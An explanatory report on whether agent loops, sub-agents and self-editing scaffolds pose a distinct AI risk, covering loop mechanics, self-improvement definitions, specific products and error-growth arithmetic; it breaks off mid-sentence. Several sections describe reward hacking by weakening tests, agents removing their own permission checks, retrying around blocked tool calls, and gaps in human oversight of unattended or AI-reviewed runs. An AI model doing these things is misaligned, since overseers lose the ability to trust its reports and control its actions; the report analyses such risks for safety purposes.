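# Agent Loops and Self-Improving Scaffolds: Are They a Distinct Source of AI Risk?

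## What is an agent loop, and how does it differ from a single model call?

In an agent loop, software acts on an AI model's output and feeds the result back as part of the model's next input, repeating this until the task ends. AI systems that write software, browse the web or run experiments on a computer work this way. Some also keep notes from one task to the next, start more copies of the same model, edit the software that runs them, or help train the models that will replace them. People disagree about whether these loops create a new kind of danger or only more of the dangers that AI models already pose, and both sides often use the same words for quite different arrangements.

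A language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces text in response. Its output depends on its weights, which are numbers (often many billions of them) that are set during training and don't change in ordinary use. In a single call, the model receives one prompt and returns one response, and nothing is fed back into it. The model keeps no record of the call, so when a chatbot user asks a second question, the software sends the earlier exchange again along with the new question, and the model reads all of it.

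The software around the model is called the scaffold, or harness. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines the scaffold as everything that turns a model into an agent: standing instructions, tools, memory stores, the code that coordinates them, and stopping rules. Under this definition, a model running in a loop with tools and memory is an agent, but the same model called once on its own is not.

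### One bug, fixed two ways

A software test is a short program that runs part of a larger program and checks the result. Suppose three tests of a website's login code fail. With a single call, a programmer copies the code and error messages into a prompt, asks for a correction and gets back text. The programmer decides whether to use it and, if so, pastes it into the file and runs the tests again. The model cannot open a relevant file that the programmer left out, and it receives no sign that its correction was wrong unless the programmer writes a second prompt.

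Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses the same job in its developer documentation to show how a loop runs. The user's prompt is "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". On the first pass, the model outputs a tool call, which is text in a set format that the scaffold treats as a command. The command here is to run the tests, so the scaffold runs them and adds the report, which shows three failures, to the model's input. On the second pass, the model requests two files, the login code and its tests, and the scaffold adds their contents. On the third, the model requests an edit to the login code and another test run, and all three tests pass. On the fourth, the model outputs a sentence saying that the bug is fixed, with no tool call, and the loop ends.

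An agent loop starts with a prompt, x₀. The model produces an output, y₁, and acting on that output gives a result, r₁. The second prompt is x₀, y₁ and r₁ joined end to end, the third adds y₂ and r₂, and so on. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, where each prompt begins with the whole of the previous one. The model's weights are the same on every pass, so each pass taken alone is an ordinary single call, and a sceptic can fairly ask what the loop adds.

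One difference is their effect on the world, since the loop changed a file while the single call only produced text that a person could ignore. According to Bolin, a coding agent's main output is often the code it writes or edits on the user's machine, and its closing message only signals that the work is over. A mistake can therefore take effect before anyone has read it.

The loop also supplied feedback. By the third iteration, the model's input included the actual test failures and code, and the next test report would have revealed a bad edit in time for another try. Loops are useful mostly because of this feedback, but its value depends on how accurately the signal reflects success. If the agent had weakened the tests instead of repairing the login code, the report would have shown the same three tests passing.

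The input also grows during a run, and a long run can exceed the context window, which is the limit on how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a model can handle in one call. Both companies' scaffolds deal with this through compaction, which replaces the older part of the history with something shorter. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost in the process, and advises developers to put lasting rules in a file that the scaffold reinserts with every request. Even without compaction, the share of the input that a person wrote shrinks as the run goes on, because the scaffold keeps adding the model's own output and the results of its actions.

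Last, the loop needs a stopping rule. In the login example, it stops when the model responds without calling a tool, whether or not the tests pass. A developer can also cap the number of passes, though a cap of two would have stopped this run before the edit. Anthropic notes that without a cap, an open-ended prompt such as "improve this codebase" can run for a long time.

### Weights, scaffold and temporary state

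A compact notation for all this comes from Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*. They write an agent at time t as a pair:

Aₜ = (θₜ, Σₜ), where Σₜ = (pₜ, mₜ, Tₜ, gₜ)

Here θ stands for the weights and Σ for the scaffold. The scaffold consists of prompts and standing instructions (p), memory and the rules for storing and retrieving it (m), tools and the means of calling them (T), and control logic (g), which includes scheduling and safety constraints. The agent also has a temporary execution state X, which holds intermediate plans and short-term working memory. It typically discards X when the task ends. θ and Σ together determine the probability of each action given X.

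In the login example, X was the growing record of failures, file contents and edits. Neither θ nor Σ changed. The repaired file remained after the run, but it is part of the environment the agent acted on, not part of the agent.

Ren and colleagues define self-improvement as a further step, in which the agent's own activity leads to a change in θ or Σ:

Aₜ₊₁ = U(A₁, …, Aₜ; signal from running Aₜ)

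The signal may be test results, criticisms of earlier attempts or proposed edits. U is the rule that turns the signal into an update and commits it. A change counts as self-improvement only if it outlasts the task and results from the agent's own operation. If an engineer reads the logs and rewrites the prompt, Σ changes, but the agent has not improved itself. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) uses the same notation for agents whose θ never changes and whose Σ is stored as ordinary source code, so that people or programs can inspect an edit before it takes effect.

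The distinction between X and memory is less firm than the notation makes it look. Anthropic's software can save a finished session and restore its full context later, so temporary state from one session can become the starting point for further work. Whether state is temporary therefore depends partly on what the operator chooses to keep.

### Five cases

With this notation, five arrangements that people tend to run together come apart.

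| Case | What changes | How long the change lasts | Self-improvement? | Recursive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | Nothing in the agent | No lasting change | No | No |
| Loop within a task | X | Until the task ends | No | No |
| Memory kept across tasks | m | Until someone or something deletes it | Yes, if the agent's own notes help later runs | Rarely: the notes would have to improve how the agent changes itself |
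| Scaffold rewritten by the agent | p, T, g or all of Σ | Until a later edit reverses it | Yes, if the edits help | Only if the new scaffold is better at producing further improvements |
| Successor with new weights | θ, often Σ as well | For the life of the successor | Yes, so far as the AI system did the work | Only if the successor is better at building the next one |

The login bug illustrates the last three. An agent uses memory when it writes down "these tests need the database running" and retrieves the note a week later. It rewrites its scaffold when it edits its own control code so that it always runs the tests before finishing. It contributes to a successor when records of its successful repairs become training data for a new model.

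Ren and colleagues' notation includes memory in the scaffold, but this report separates memory from other scaffold edits because they can affect later runs differently. A note adds information to later prompts, whereas an edit to the control logic can remove the stopping rule or permission check that would have constrained those runs.

Chen and colleagues define self-improvement more broadly than Ren and colleagues do, and include revising a draft within one task. They rank the forms of self-improvement by how long the changes last. A revised draft is lost when the episode ends, while changes to the scaffold accumulate indefinitely. For questions of risk, this ranking matters more than whether revising a draft counts as self-improvement. The word "improvement" is also slightly misleading, because it describes the aim, and a lasting change that an agent makes to itself can leave it worse.

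Two 2026 papers define "recursive" self-improvement differently. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term loosely. In each round, the system generates a candidate change to itself, gathers feedback on it, and decides what to retain. The process is recursive if the updated system then carries out later tasks and produces further changes. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is stricter. It calls the mechanism that proposes, evaluates and applies changes the improver, and reserves "recursive" for cases in which the improver itself gets better. An agent that becomes much better at fixing bugs while its way of finding improvements stays the same would not meet this stricter definition.

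Some real systems fit the looser definition but not the stricter one. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) presents Recuris, an agent that revises its own memory while both the model and the improvement procedure stay fixed. Zhou and colleagues include Recuris in their survey of recursive methods, but it does not meet the stricter definition because its improvement procedure does not change. The stricter definition is worth keeping because the fear of runaway progress depends on the improver itself getting better. If the improver never changes, each round relies on the same fixed ability to find the next gain. Liu and colleagues also describe a test for whether the improver has improved, in which the old and new improvers get the same starting agent and the same budget, and their gains are compared.

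### From Good to Auto-GPT

The idea is much older than language models. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that surpasses humans at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine "could design even better machines", and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. In the terms above, this is an argument about successors. It does not show that each generation will be able to make the next improvement.

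Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising the phrase "recursive self-improvement". Heusser (2026), in the blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces it to an essay Yudkowsky wrote around 2002 and notes that he did not have neural networks in mind. "Seed AI" then meant a program that could understand and rewrite its own source code. The closest thing today is an agent that edits its own scaffold, since a scaffold is readable code and model weights are not. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a post of 1 December 2008, Yudkowsky argued that a process good at developing other processes should, when applied to itself, either flatline or "FOOM", his word for an abrupt escalation. He thought progress at anything like a human pace was very unlikely.

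For years this remained theory, as with the Gödel machine, a formal design for a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was worthwhile. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, and within weeks hobbyists were running it in loops. Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, a free program by the developer Toran Bruce Richards, chained GPT-4's outputs together to pursue any goal a user typed in. On 1 April, in a post reproduced in The Decoder's *GPT-4 goes a little AGI with Auto-GPT*, Richards announced that the program could now write and execute code, which allowed it to "recursively debug, develop and self-improve". Some people took this literally and warned that strangers on the internet were building self-improving systems outside any laboratory's control.

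The programs were modest. According to the encyclopaedia article *Auto GPT*, the software could not modify the GPT models and did not ordinarily have access to its own base code. Gizmodo's *Yo dawg, I heard you like AI…* found that people used it mainly for lists and simple research, and that by default it asked the user's permission for each task. Fortune (2023) reported that the original version of BabyAGI, a popular rival, did not execute its own responses, though other developers soon built versions that did. These programs ran loops within a task and stored some data, whereas the warnings of 2023 were about rewritten scaffolds and successors.

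Both have since become active fields of engineering. Chen and colleagues collected 1,250 papers on self-improvement from 2024 to mid-2026, three quarters of them posted in 2026. Nearly all study what Chen's team calls bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed external standard. Very few study systems that also change the standard. In summer 2026, Der Spiegel (2026) quoted Anthropic as saying that recursively self-improving systems did not yet exist but "could arrive before most institutions are prepared".

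Salvaggio doubts it, and compares a closed loop of AI systems to a microphone held up to its own loudspeaker, where the sound degrades with each pass. The comparison fits a loop that takes in nothing from outside, but it fits the login example poorly because the test reports kept bringing in facts that the model had not produced.

### What would make the risk distinct

Agents can do harm, but the loop is a distinct source of risk only if it has some property that the model calls inside it lack. Four tests would show whether it does.

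1. **Failures that single calls cannot produce.** An instruction lost in compaction is a candidate, because it takes a long history for there to be anything to compact. A sceptic can reply that the model would behave just as badly in a single call if someone handed it the same shortened history. That is true, but in the loop nobody chose that input, and the run as a whole went from a correct instruction to a violation of it.

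2. **Harm that grows with iterations while the quality of each call stays fixed.** Some growth is trivial. If one call does expected harm h, then n unrelated calls do nh, and no loop is needed. Let H(n) be the expected harm from a loop of n calls of the same quality. Looping adds something of its own when H(n)/n rises with n, that is, when earlier mistakes make later ones more likely or more costly. Liu and colleagues warn of errors accumulating in this way across rounds of self-improvement. Feedback pushes in the other direction, since a later call can repair an earlier one, so the sign of the effect is a matter for measurement.

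3. **Failures that tests of single calls miss.** Behaviour depends on θ, Σ and X together. A developer who tests a model on prompts written in advance has sampled θ under one scaffold and under inputs that a person composed, whereas the inputs late in a loop come from the loop. If the agent has edited Σ in the meantime, the tested combination no longer exists. The sceptic's best answer would be to collect the inputs from long runs, replay them one at a time and catch the same failures.

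4. **A need for safeguards of their own.** A cap on the number of passes means nothing for a single call. Anthropic offers such caps, along with spending limits that also count sub-agents (further model runs that the agent starts) and checks that can block a tool call before it runs. When a check blocks a call, the refusal goes back to the model as a result, and the model typically tries another approach, so a refusal that would end a single exchange becomes one more piece of feedback. Gaps between components matter too: Bolin notes that the sandbox around Codex's own command-line tool does not extend to tools from other providers. The existence of these controls proves little by itself, since developers also want them to save money. The test is whether serious harm gets through when they are missing and a filter on each separate response is in place.

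The answers may differ across the five cases. An agent that works on one bug in a loop and then forgets it may fail in ways that no single call could, without affecting its next run. But if an agent deletes its own permission check, every later run starts without one.

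## Which current systems loop, start copies of themselves or rewrite themselves?

Most AI agents in use at the end of 2026 run the same short algorithm as the login example. Some products add a timer that starts the agent when nobody is present, or let it hand work to sub-agents. At least one popular product also lets the agent rewrite some of its own instructions.

### The loop, step by step

```
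history = instructions + tool descriptions + user's request
steps = 0;  cost = 0

repeat:
    context = build_context(history)     # shorten the history if it is too long
    output  = call_model(context)
    history = history + output
    action  = parse(output)

    if there is no action:  stop ("finished")

    if the action needs approval and the user refuses:
        result = "refused"
    else:
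        result = run_tool(action)

    history = history + result
    steps = steps + 1;  cost = cost + price of this pass
    if steps >= max_steps or cost >= max_cost:  stop ("limit reached")
```

The pattern goes back to ReAct, a method that Shunyu Yao and colleagues published in 2022. It prompts a model to alternate between written reasoning and actions such as searches, and adds each action's result to the next prompt. Auto-GPT and BabyAGI made the pattern widely known in 2023, but they often repeated steps or lost track of the task. The algorithm has changed little since then, but today's models are far better at working inside it and the scaffolds have more controls.

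To build the context, the agent assembles everything the model will read on this pass. Bolin explains that each message in Codex has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from most to least weight). Codex adds a description of what the agent may do without permission, then any standing instructions and the working directory, then the user's request. Because each pass sends the whole history again, the total text sent grows with the square of the number of passes. If each pass adds k tokens, N passes send about kN(N+1)/2 tokens. At 1,000 tokens per pass, a run of 100 passes sends about 5 million tokens, although its history is 100,000 tokens long. Providers avoid most of the extra computation by reusing their work on the part of the prompt that hasn't changed.

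When the history gets too long, the scaffold compacts it. Developers using Anthropic's software can save the full transcript first and list what the summary must keep. Codex now replaces the old history with a shorter list that includes an encrypted item, which the model can use but the user can't read. Someone checking a long run therefore can't tell from that item which early instructions survived.

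After the model call, the scaffold checks the output for tool calls. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, one output can contain several. Calls that only read files can run in parallel, but the software runs edits and commands one at a time so that they don't conflict.

Some tool calls need approval first. In Anthropic's default mode, an action that no rule covers goes to an approval function supplied by the developer, and the software refuses the action if there is no such function. Another mode accepts file edits automatically, and a third lets a second AI model decide. A fourth skips nearly all approval requests, and Anthropic recommends it only for isolated environments. "Approval" can therefore mean a person's decision, a rule written in advance or another model's output, and only the first involves a person while the agent is running.

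The last step is the stopping rule. Anthropic's development kit sets no limit on steps or spending unless the developer adds one. When a run ends, the kit returns a code that distinguishes an ordinary finish from a step limit, a budget limit or a crash. The code for an ordinary finish is "success", which means only that the loop ended normally, so a program that checks only the code would accept a wrong fix.

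### Systems built on the loop

The systems below differ mainly in where the next input comes from and in what remains after the run.

| System | What is fed back | What persists | Who or what can stop it | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent (Claude Code, Codex) | Tool results and user messages | Edited files, and the session if the user keeps it | The user; step or cost limits | Loop within a task |
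| Restart loop | Files left by the last attempt | Those files | A passing test; the person running the script | Loop within a task, plus memory if the agent leaves itself notes |
| Scheduled job (OpenClaw) | New events and the job's notes | The job, its notes and its run history | The owner, who can disable or delete the job | Memory kept across tasks |
| Experiment loop (autoresearch) | The score of each training run | Changes to the training code | The person who started it | Loop within a task |
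| Sub-agents | Each sub-agent's final report | Edited files | The user; depth, number and cost limits | Loop within a task |
| Recursive language model | Answers about parts of the input | Only the final answer | The program hosting it | Loop within a task |
| Learned skills (OpenClaw) | Past conversations | Instructions for later runs | The owner, who can undo edits or switch the feature off | Scaffold rewritten by the agent |

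The names of coding agents can make it hard to tell the model from the scaffold. Anthropic describes Claude Code as the harness, or scaffold, and Claude as the model inside it. A user watching Claude Code work can interrupt the loop at any point, so in ordinary use a person helps decide when it stops.

A restart loop removes some of that judgment. A short script starts a coding agent with a fixed prompt, waits for it to finish, runs a test and starts the agent again if the test fails. Programmers often call this a Ralph loop, after a version that the developer Geoffrey Huntley popularised in 2025. Each attempt begins with an empty history, so the agent learns about earlier attempts only from the files they left behind. This avoids compaction, but the agent can no longer end the work by reporting that it is stuck, because the script will start it again.

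Restarting also gives the agent more chances at reward hacking, which means passing a test without doing what the test was meant to measure. Suppose an agent cannot solve a problem honestly but has a 1% chance of cheating the test successfully on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it succeeds within 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The script would stop after the first successful cheat and report a pass.

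With OpenClaw, the user doesn't have to start each run either. It is a free personal agent that runs on its owner's machine and communicates through messaging apps. According to a third-party guide, *OpenClaw*, it launched in late January 2026 and had 373,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub by May. Its scheduler stores jobs and starts the agent at set times, and an incoming email or a signal from another service can also start a run. Owners can write "standing orders", which the scaffold inserts into every session. According to OpenClaw's *Automation*, these orders give the agent permanent authority over defined areas of work.

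Initial setup creates one job of this kind. By default, the agent wakes every 30 minutes, checks whether anything needs attention and sends nothing if it finds nothing. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes private notes attached to each job, which the agent reads at the start of a run and can rewrite during it. The noon check may start from text the agent wrote at 11:30, with no new message from a person since. The agent cannot use this access to change other jobs. If the owner deletes the default job, a restart does not restore it.

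Software projects also let events, such as a proposed change to the code, start agents. *GHAgentCI* (2026) followed repositories (projects' stores of code) with automated workflows that call coding agents. An estimated 10% had dropped these workflows within a month and 44% within a year, so owners evidently do switch such loops off. Not all of these were separate decisions, since 33 repositories belonging to the software company Pulumi removed their Copilot setup together.

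Among agent loops, the experiment loop looks most like AI research. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy set a coding agent to improve the code that trains a small language model, and called the system autoresearch. Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* describes how the agent changes the training code, trains the model for exactly five minutes and reads a score for how well the model predicts text held back from training. The agent saves better settings as new versions of the code. The five-minute limit makes very different changes comparable but doesn't limit how many experiments the agent runs. Fortune (2026) reported that in one two-day run the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved training time. Applying those changes to a somewhat larger model made training 11% faster.

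Autoresearch is a loop within a task because the agent's own weights and scaffold stayed the same. The agent improved a much smaller model that does not replace it. The same procedure would belong to the successor case if the improved code trained the next version of the agent. AI companies have partly reached that point. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, but that no system could yet design and develop its successor without people.

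### Sub-agents and recursive calls

An agent starts a sub-agent by calling a tool, and the sub-agent then runs its own loop. In Claude Code, the main agent writes a message describing the task, the sub-agent works on it with a fresh context, and its final report returns as a tool result. The main agent adds only that report to its history, so it can delegate a long search without filling its context. By default, general-purpose sub-agents run on the same model as their parent. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* also describes a "fork", which inherits the whole conversation and is the nearest thing in Claude Code to an agent copying itself.

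An ordinary sub-agent starts with a fresh context, so it can miss instructions the user gave earlier. If the user said to leave a certain folder alone, the sub-agent doesn't receive that rule unless the task message repeats it or the project's instruction file includes it. Two of the built-in sub-agents, which do research and planning, don't load that file. Anthropic advises asking for the rule to be restated when delegating.

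Sub-agents' reports also need care, because a sub-agent may have read web pages that no person has checked. Claude Code scans each report for text that imitates the scaffold's own messages and marks what it finds. It also labels the report as sub-agent output and adds a note that any approval claimed in it does not count as the user's. Anthropic does not present the scan as a test for malicious content, and later tool calls still go through the usual permission checks. Permission requests from background sub-agents appear in the user's main session. If the user grants one for the rest of the session, the permission also applies to the main agent.

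Sub-agents can start sub-agents of their own, and the numbers then grow quickly. Suppose each agent starts b sub-agents, down to d levels below the main agent. The total number of runs is:

1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ = (bᵈ⁺¹ − 1) / (b − 1)

With b = 4 and d = 3, the total is 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 runs. At an assumed 50 cents a run, a single request would cost $42.50. A fifth sub-agent for each agent would raise the total to 156 runs, while a fourth level would raise it to 341. This faster growth is one reason to limit depth. Another is that deep runs are harder to supervise, and 64 of the 85 runs take place three levels below the agent that received the user's request.

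Claude Code allows three levels of sub-agents by default and 20 sub-agents running at once. In the example, the first two levels contain 4 + 16 = 20 sub-agents. If these all count as running while they wait for help, the third level cannot start. But new sub-agents can start as others finish, and Claude Code does not limit the total number a session can start. A spending limit is therefore a more dependable control. Once a session reaches it, Claude Code refuses to start more sub-agents and stops those running in the background. For larger jobs, Anthropic also offers agent teams, an experimental feature that is off by default, in which a lead session assigns work to other sessions that can message one another directly.

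OpenClaw's defaults permit a deeper tree, with five levels and up to five active sub-agents for each agent. A full tree would contain 3,906 runs, though another default limits how many can run at once to eight. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* explains that results travel up one level at a time and each parent combines what it receives, so a finding from the bottom level passes through four intermediate agents before it reaches the main one. When the owner cancels an agent, OpenClaw also cancels everything below it, since the descendants could otherwise keep running without the agent that would have used their results. The cancellation can fail partway, in which case a reset reports the failure and leaves the conversation in place.

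Recursive language models, which Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab proposed in 2025, use the same branching to read inputs that are too long for one call. The long input sits in a programming environment outside the model's context. The model writes code that searches the input, splits it into parts and calls a model on each part, and then it combines the answers. For example, splitting an input of 1.6 million tokens four ways at each of three levels gives 64 pieces of 25,000 tokens. The 64 bottom calls read the pieces, and the other 21 divide the work and combine the results. No single call reads the whole input, so the final answer depends on what the lower calls report.

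### An agent that edits its own instructions

OpenClaw also lets the agent write "learned skills", which are procedures, sometimes with scripts attached, for tasks the owner is likely to repeat. Later sessions load these skills. For example, an agent that struggled to release a website update might save the commands that finally worked.

OpenClaw's *Self-learning* describes a background review that is on by default. The software schedules the review after ten model calls in a conversation and starts it once the agent has been idle for 30 seconds. The same model receives the conversation again, with an added instruction to look for a lesson worth keeping. It can use only the skill-editing tool and makes at most one change. Most reviews change nothing, but any edit takes effect immediately. The owner gets a notice with an undo button on OpenClaw's control page, but notices in messaging apps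 are off by default, so an owner who never opens that page could miss the change.

In an older version of OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop*, each change began as a proposal and became a live skill only when a person applied it. This was a sensible design because, as OpenClaw explained when it introduced the feature, a user can ignore one bad answer, but a mistake in a skill "can become part of how future work is done". The current default relies on someone noticing a bad edit afterwards. Owners can restore the review step for background learning or turn background learning off, though the agent can still edit skills when they ask it to.

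The current version of OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop* still has other safeguards. It saves the previous version of a skill before each change and keeps the latest ten. It refuses an edit if a security scanner reports a critical problem, such as a password in the text. A daily process also shortens one oversized skill, and a separate model call then compares the old and new versions rule by rule. If the check still finds a lost or weakened rule after one attempt at repair, the skill stays as it was. This check is sensible, but one AI model is reviewing another's edit, and no person has to look at the edit or the review.

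Learned skills change the agent's standing instructions (p in the previous section's notation) and sometimes, through scripts, its tools (T). The skill-editing tool does not change the control logic (g) or the weights (θ). A bad skill could include an instruction to skip a safety step in later runs, but it could not delete the permission check that blocks a forbidden command. The review procedure also stays fixed, so the process is not recursive in Liu and colleagues' strict sense. Some research systems do edit their own code.

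### How long agents run without a person

The best public data come from coding agents, and most of their unattended work is short. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one stretch of work in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users grew. *SWE-chat* (2026) found a similar figure, 55 minutes, among real users of coding agents between January and September 2026, and the median was also stable.

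The similar results from these two datasets are strong evidence about supervised coding sessions, but much weaker evidence about loops that run unattended. Anthropic counted only interactive use of Claude Code, which excludes scheduled overnight jobs. The evidence on long research runs comes mainly from users' reports. The twelve researchers interviewed for *Atlas* (2026), all of whom used coding agents daily or almost daily, described runs lasting from under 30 minutes to over 19 hours.

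Running time is also a poor measure of how much an agent does. In early tests for *AgentTime* (2026), Claude Code with Opus 4.8 took 85 minutes on average to rebuild a set of programs, while Codex with GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes. They passed a similar share of the checks, 65.1% and 60.5% respectively. Running time also understates the work of sub-agents running in parallel, since four of them do forty minutes of work in ten minutes.

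Counting model calls avoids part of this problem. *87% Agent, 13% Human* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises data from 13.5 million sessions of GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, in which the agent started 87% of the model calls. The average session had 6.1 user messages and 40.6 model calls, or about 6.7 calls per message. Sessions lasted a mean of 62.6 minutes and a median of 4.2 minutes, but these figures include time spent waiting for the user.

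Staff at OpenAI use agents far more heavily. Vaughan (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, reports that their median Codex running time in June 2026 was 2.5 hours a day, and that the top 1% reached at least 71 hours. Seventy-one hours a day is equivalent to about three agents running around the clock. Of the staff, 28.6% regularly oversaw five or more agents at once, too many for one person to follow every step, even if each agent often stops to ask questions. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* found that over 70% of users outside the company in May 2026 had given Codex a task that would take a person more than an hour, though Codex may have needed only minutes.

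People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But the experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of stretches of work compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they watch the work and step in when needed. That is plausible when the user is at the keyboard, but it doesn't apply to scheduled runs that no one is watching.

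Approval is also less common on harder tasks. In a sample of just under a million tool calls by Anthropic's business customers and other developers, 87% of calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Overall, 73% appeared to have a person in the loop, and 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared to take an irreversible action, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude itself made these classifications, and Anthropic often cannot see what checks a customer has added.

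## Do errors grow or shrink as a loop runs longer?

A run of a hundred model calls has a hundred chances for a mistake, and often nobody reads the intermediate outputs. According to a well-known argument, such runs almost always fail. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, then at Meta, presented a version of this argument on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" for a 2023 debate at New York University. An autoregressive model writes one piece of text at a time, each depending on the pieces before it. LeCun's version was about the words in a single long answer, but the same arithmetic applies to an agent's steps.

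If each step fails independently with probability p and nothing repairs the failures, the chance that all n steps succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.01, this is about 37% for 100 steps and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 steps.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the same formula for length. If each step succeeds with probability a, a model can complete ln(s)/ln(a) steps with overall success rate s. At 99% accuracy per step, the model has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9%, 693 steps. That improvement would look trivial on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long. The formula therefore sets no fixed limit on the length of a loop, though long loops need a very low rate of uncorrected error.

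First, the formula leaves out correction. If the loop catches and repairs 90% of its errors, the rate of surviving errors falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and the chance of a clean run of 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. But if the same check also spoils 1% of the correct steps, the error rate after checking is about 1.1% per step, and the chance of a clean run drops to 33%, slightly worse than with no checking. Correct steps are so much more common than wrong ones that spoiling 1% of them adds more errors than the check removes.

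### When one error causes another

The formula also treats errors as unrelated, whereas in a loop one mistake can cause others. This is error amplification. Let m be the average number of further surviving errors that each surviving error causes. One original error leads to m errors directly, m² through those, and so on, so the expected total is:

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m), for m below 1

The total is 2 at m = 0.5 and 10 at m = 0.9. At m = 1 or more, the sum has no bound. Epidemiologists use the same calculation for infections, where an outbreak dies out if each case infects fewer than one other person on average. Real loops eventually stop, so their totals are finite, but the threshold still matters. After 20 rounds of errors causing errors, one mistake becomes an expected total of about 9 mistakes at m = 0.9 and 64 at m = 1.1.

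Small changes in checking can determine whether errors grow or shrink. Suppose each error would cause three others without repairs, and the loop repairs a share r of all errors. Each unrepaired error then causes an average of m = 3(1 − r) new errors that also go unrepaired. Errors die out if the loop repairs 90% of them, because m is 0.3, but they multiply if it repairs only 60%, because m is 1.2.

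Amplification makes failed runs worse without making failure more common, so an operator who counts only failed runs would miss its effect. In the 100-step example with no repair, 37% of runs contain no original error, whatever the value of m. The average run has one original error, and at m = 0.9 this grows to as many as ten errors. All of them occur in the other 63% of runs, which therefore average up to 16 errors each.

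Whether harm per call keeps rising with the number of calls also depends on m. If m is between 0 and 1, the error rate per step climbs and then levels off at p/(1 − m). With p = 0.01 and m = 0.9, it climbs from 1% to 10%. Such a loop makes more errors per step than separate calls of the same quality, but harm per call would keep rising for as long as the loop runs only if m were 1 or more.

Several ordinary features of agents raise m. Suppose an agent working on the failing login tests wrongly decides that the bug is in the code that creates passwords. It edits that code, and later steps read the edited file as if it were correct. Compaction may record the wrong diagnosis as a fact and drop the evidence that would have exposed it. If the agent then starts three sub-agents, it may give all three the same diagnosis in their instructions. But a failing test, a saved earlier version of the file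 or a fresh start from the original request can each end this chain of errors.

### What time horizons can and cannot show

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps the best-known public record of how success falls as tasks get longer. It gives agents software tasks that skilled people have also attempted, and fits a curve of the agents' success rate against the time the people needed. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which this curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the figure measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent runs. When agents succeed at a task, they typically finish it several times faster than people do.

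Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that a simple model explains METR's early data. In this model, an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task, much like a radioactive atom's constant chance of decaying. Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the chance of success. The model predicts that the 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon.

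| METR's estimate | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, original figures | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, March 2026 figures | about 55 min | about 20 min | 18 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5, original figures | 289 min | 27 min | 93 min |

Ord used the original figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and judged that they fit a constant error rate closely enough, given the noise. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites later figures that put the same model on the other side of the constant-rate prediction. Opus 4.5 is much further from the prediction. It could complete tasks of nearly five hours half the time, but the tasks it could complete 80% of the time were less than a third as long as a constant error rate implies.

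Early in 2026, readers discussing the forum post *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the 50% and 80% horizons of several recent models were also no longer growing in step, as those of earlier models had. One plausible explanation they raised was that measurement noise had inflated the recent 50% figures. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 50% horizon of the next model, Opus 4.6, as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That spring, a statistical correction by METR (2026) cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier ones. The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in them could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but would barely change the estimated speed of progress.

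By November 2026, METR had added harder tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in early 2025. Loops can get through far more work than they could when LeCun made his slide. If the failure rate were constant, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would complete tasks of about 8.7 hours 80% of the time and tasks of about 23 minutes 99% of the time. The Opus 4.5 figures are a reason to doubt even those numbers.

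Ord has since changed his mind about the constant rate. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a curve that has one more parameter:

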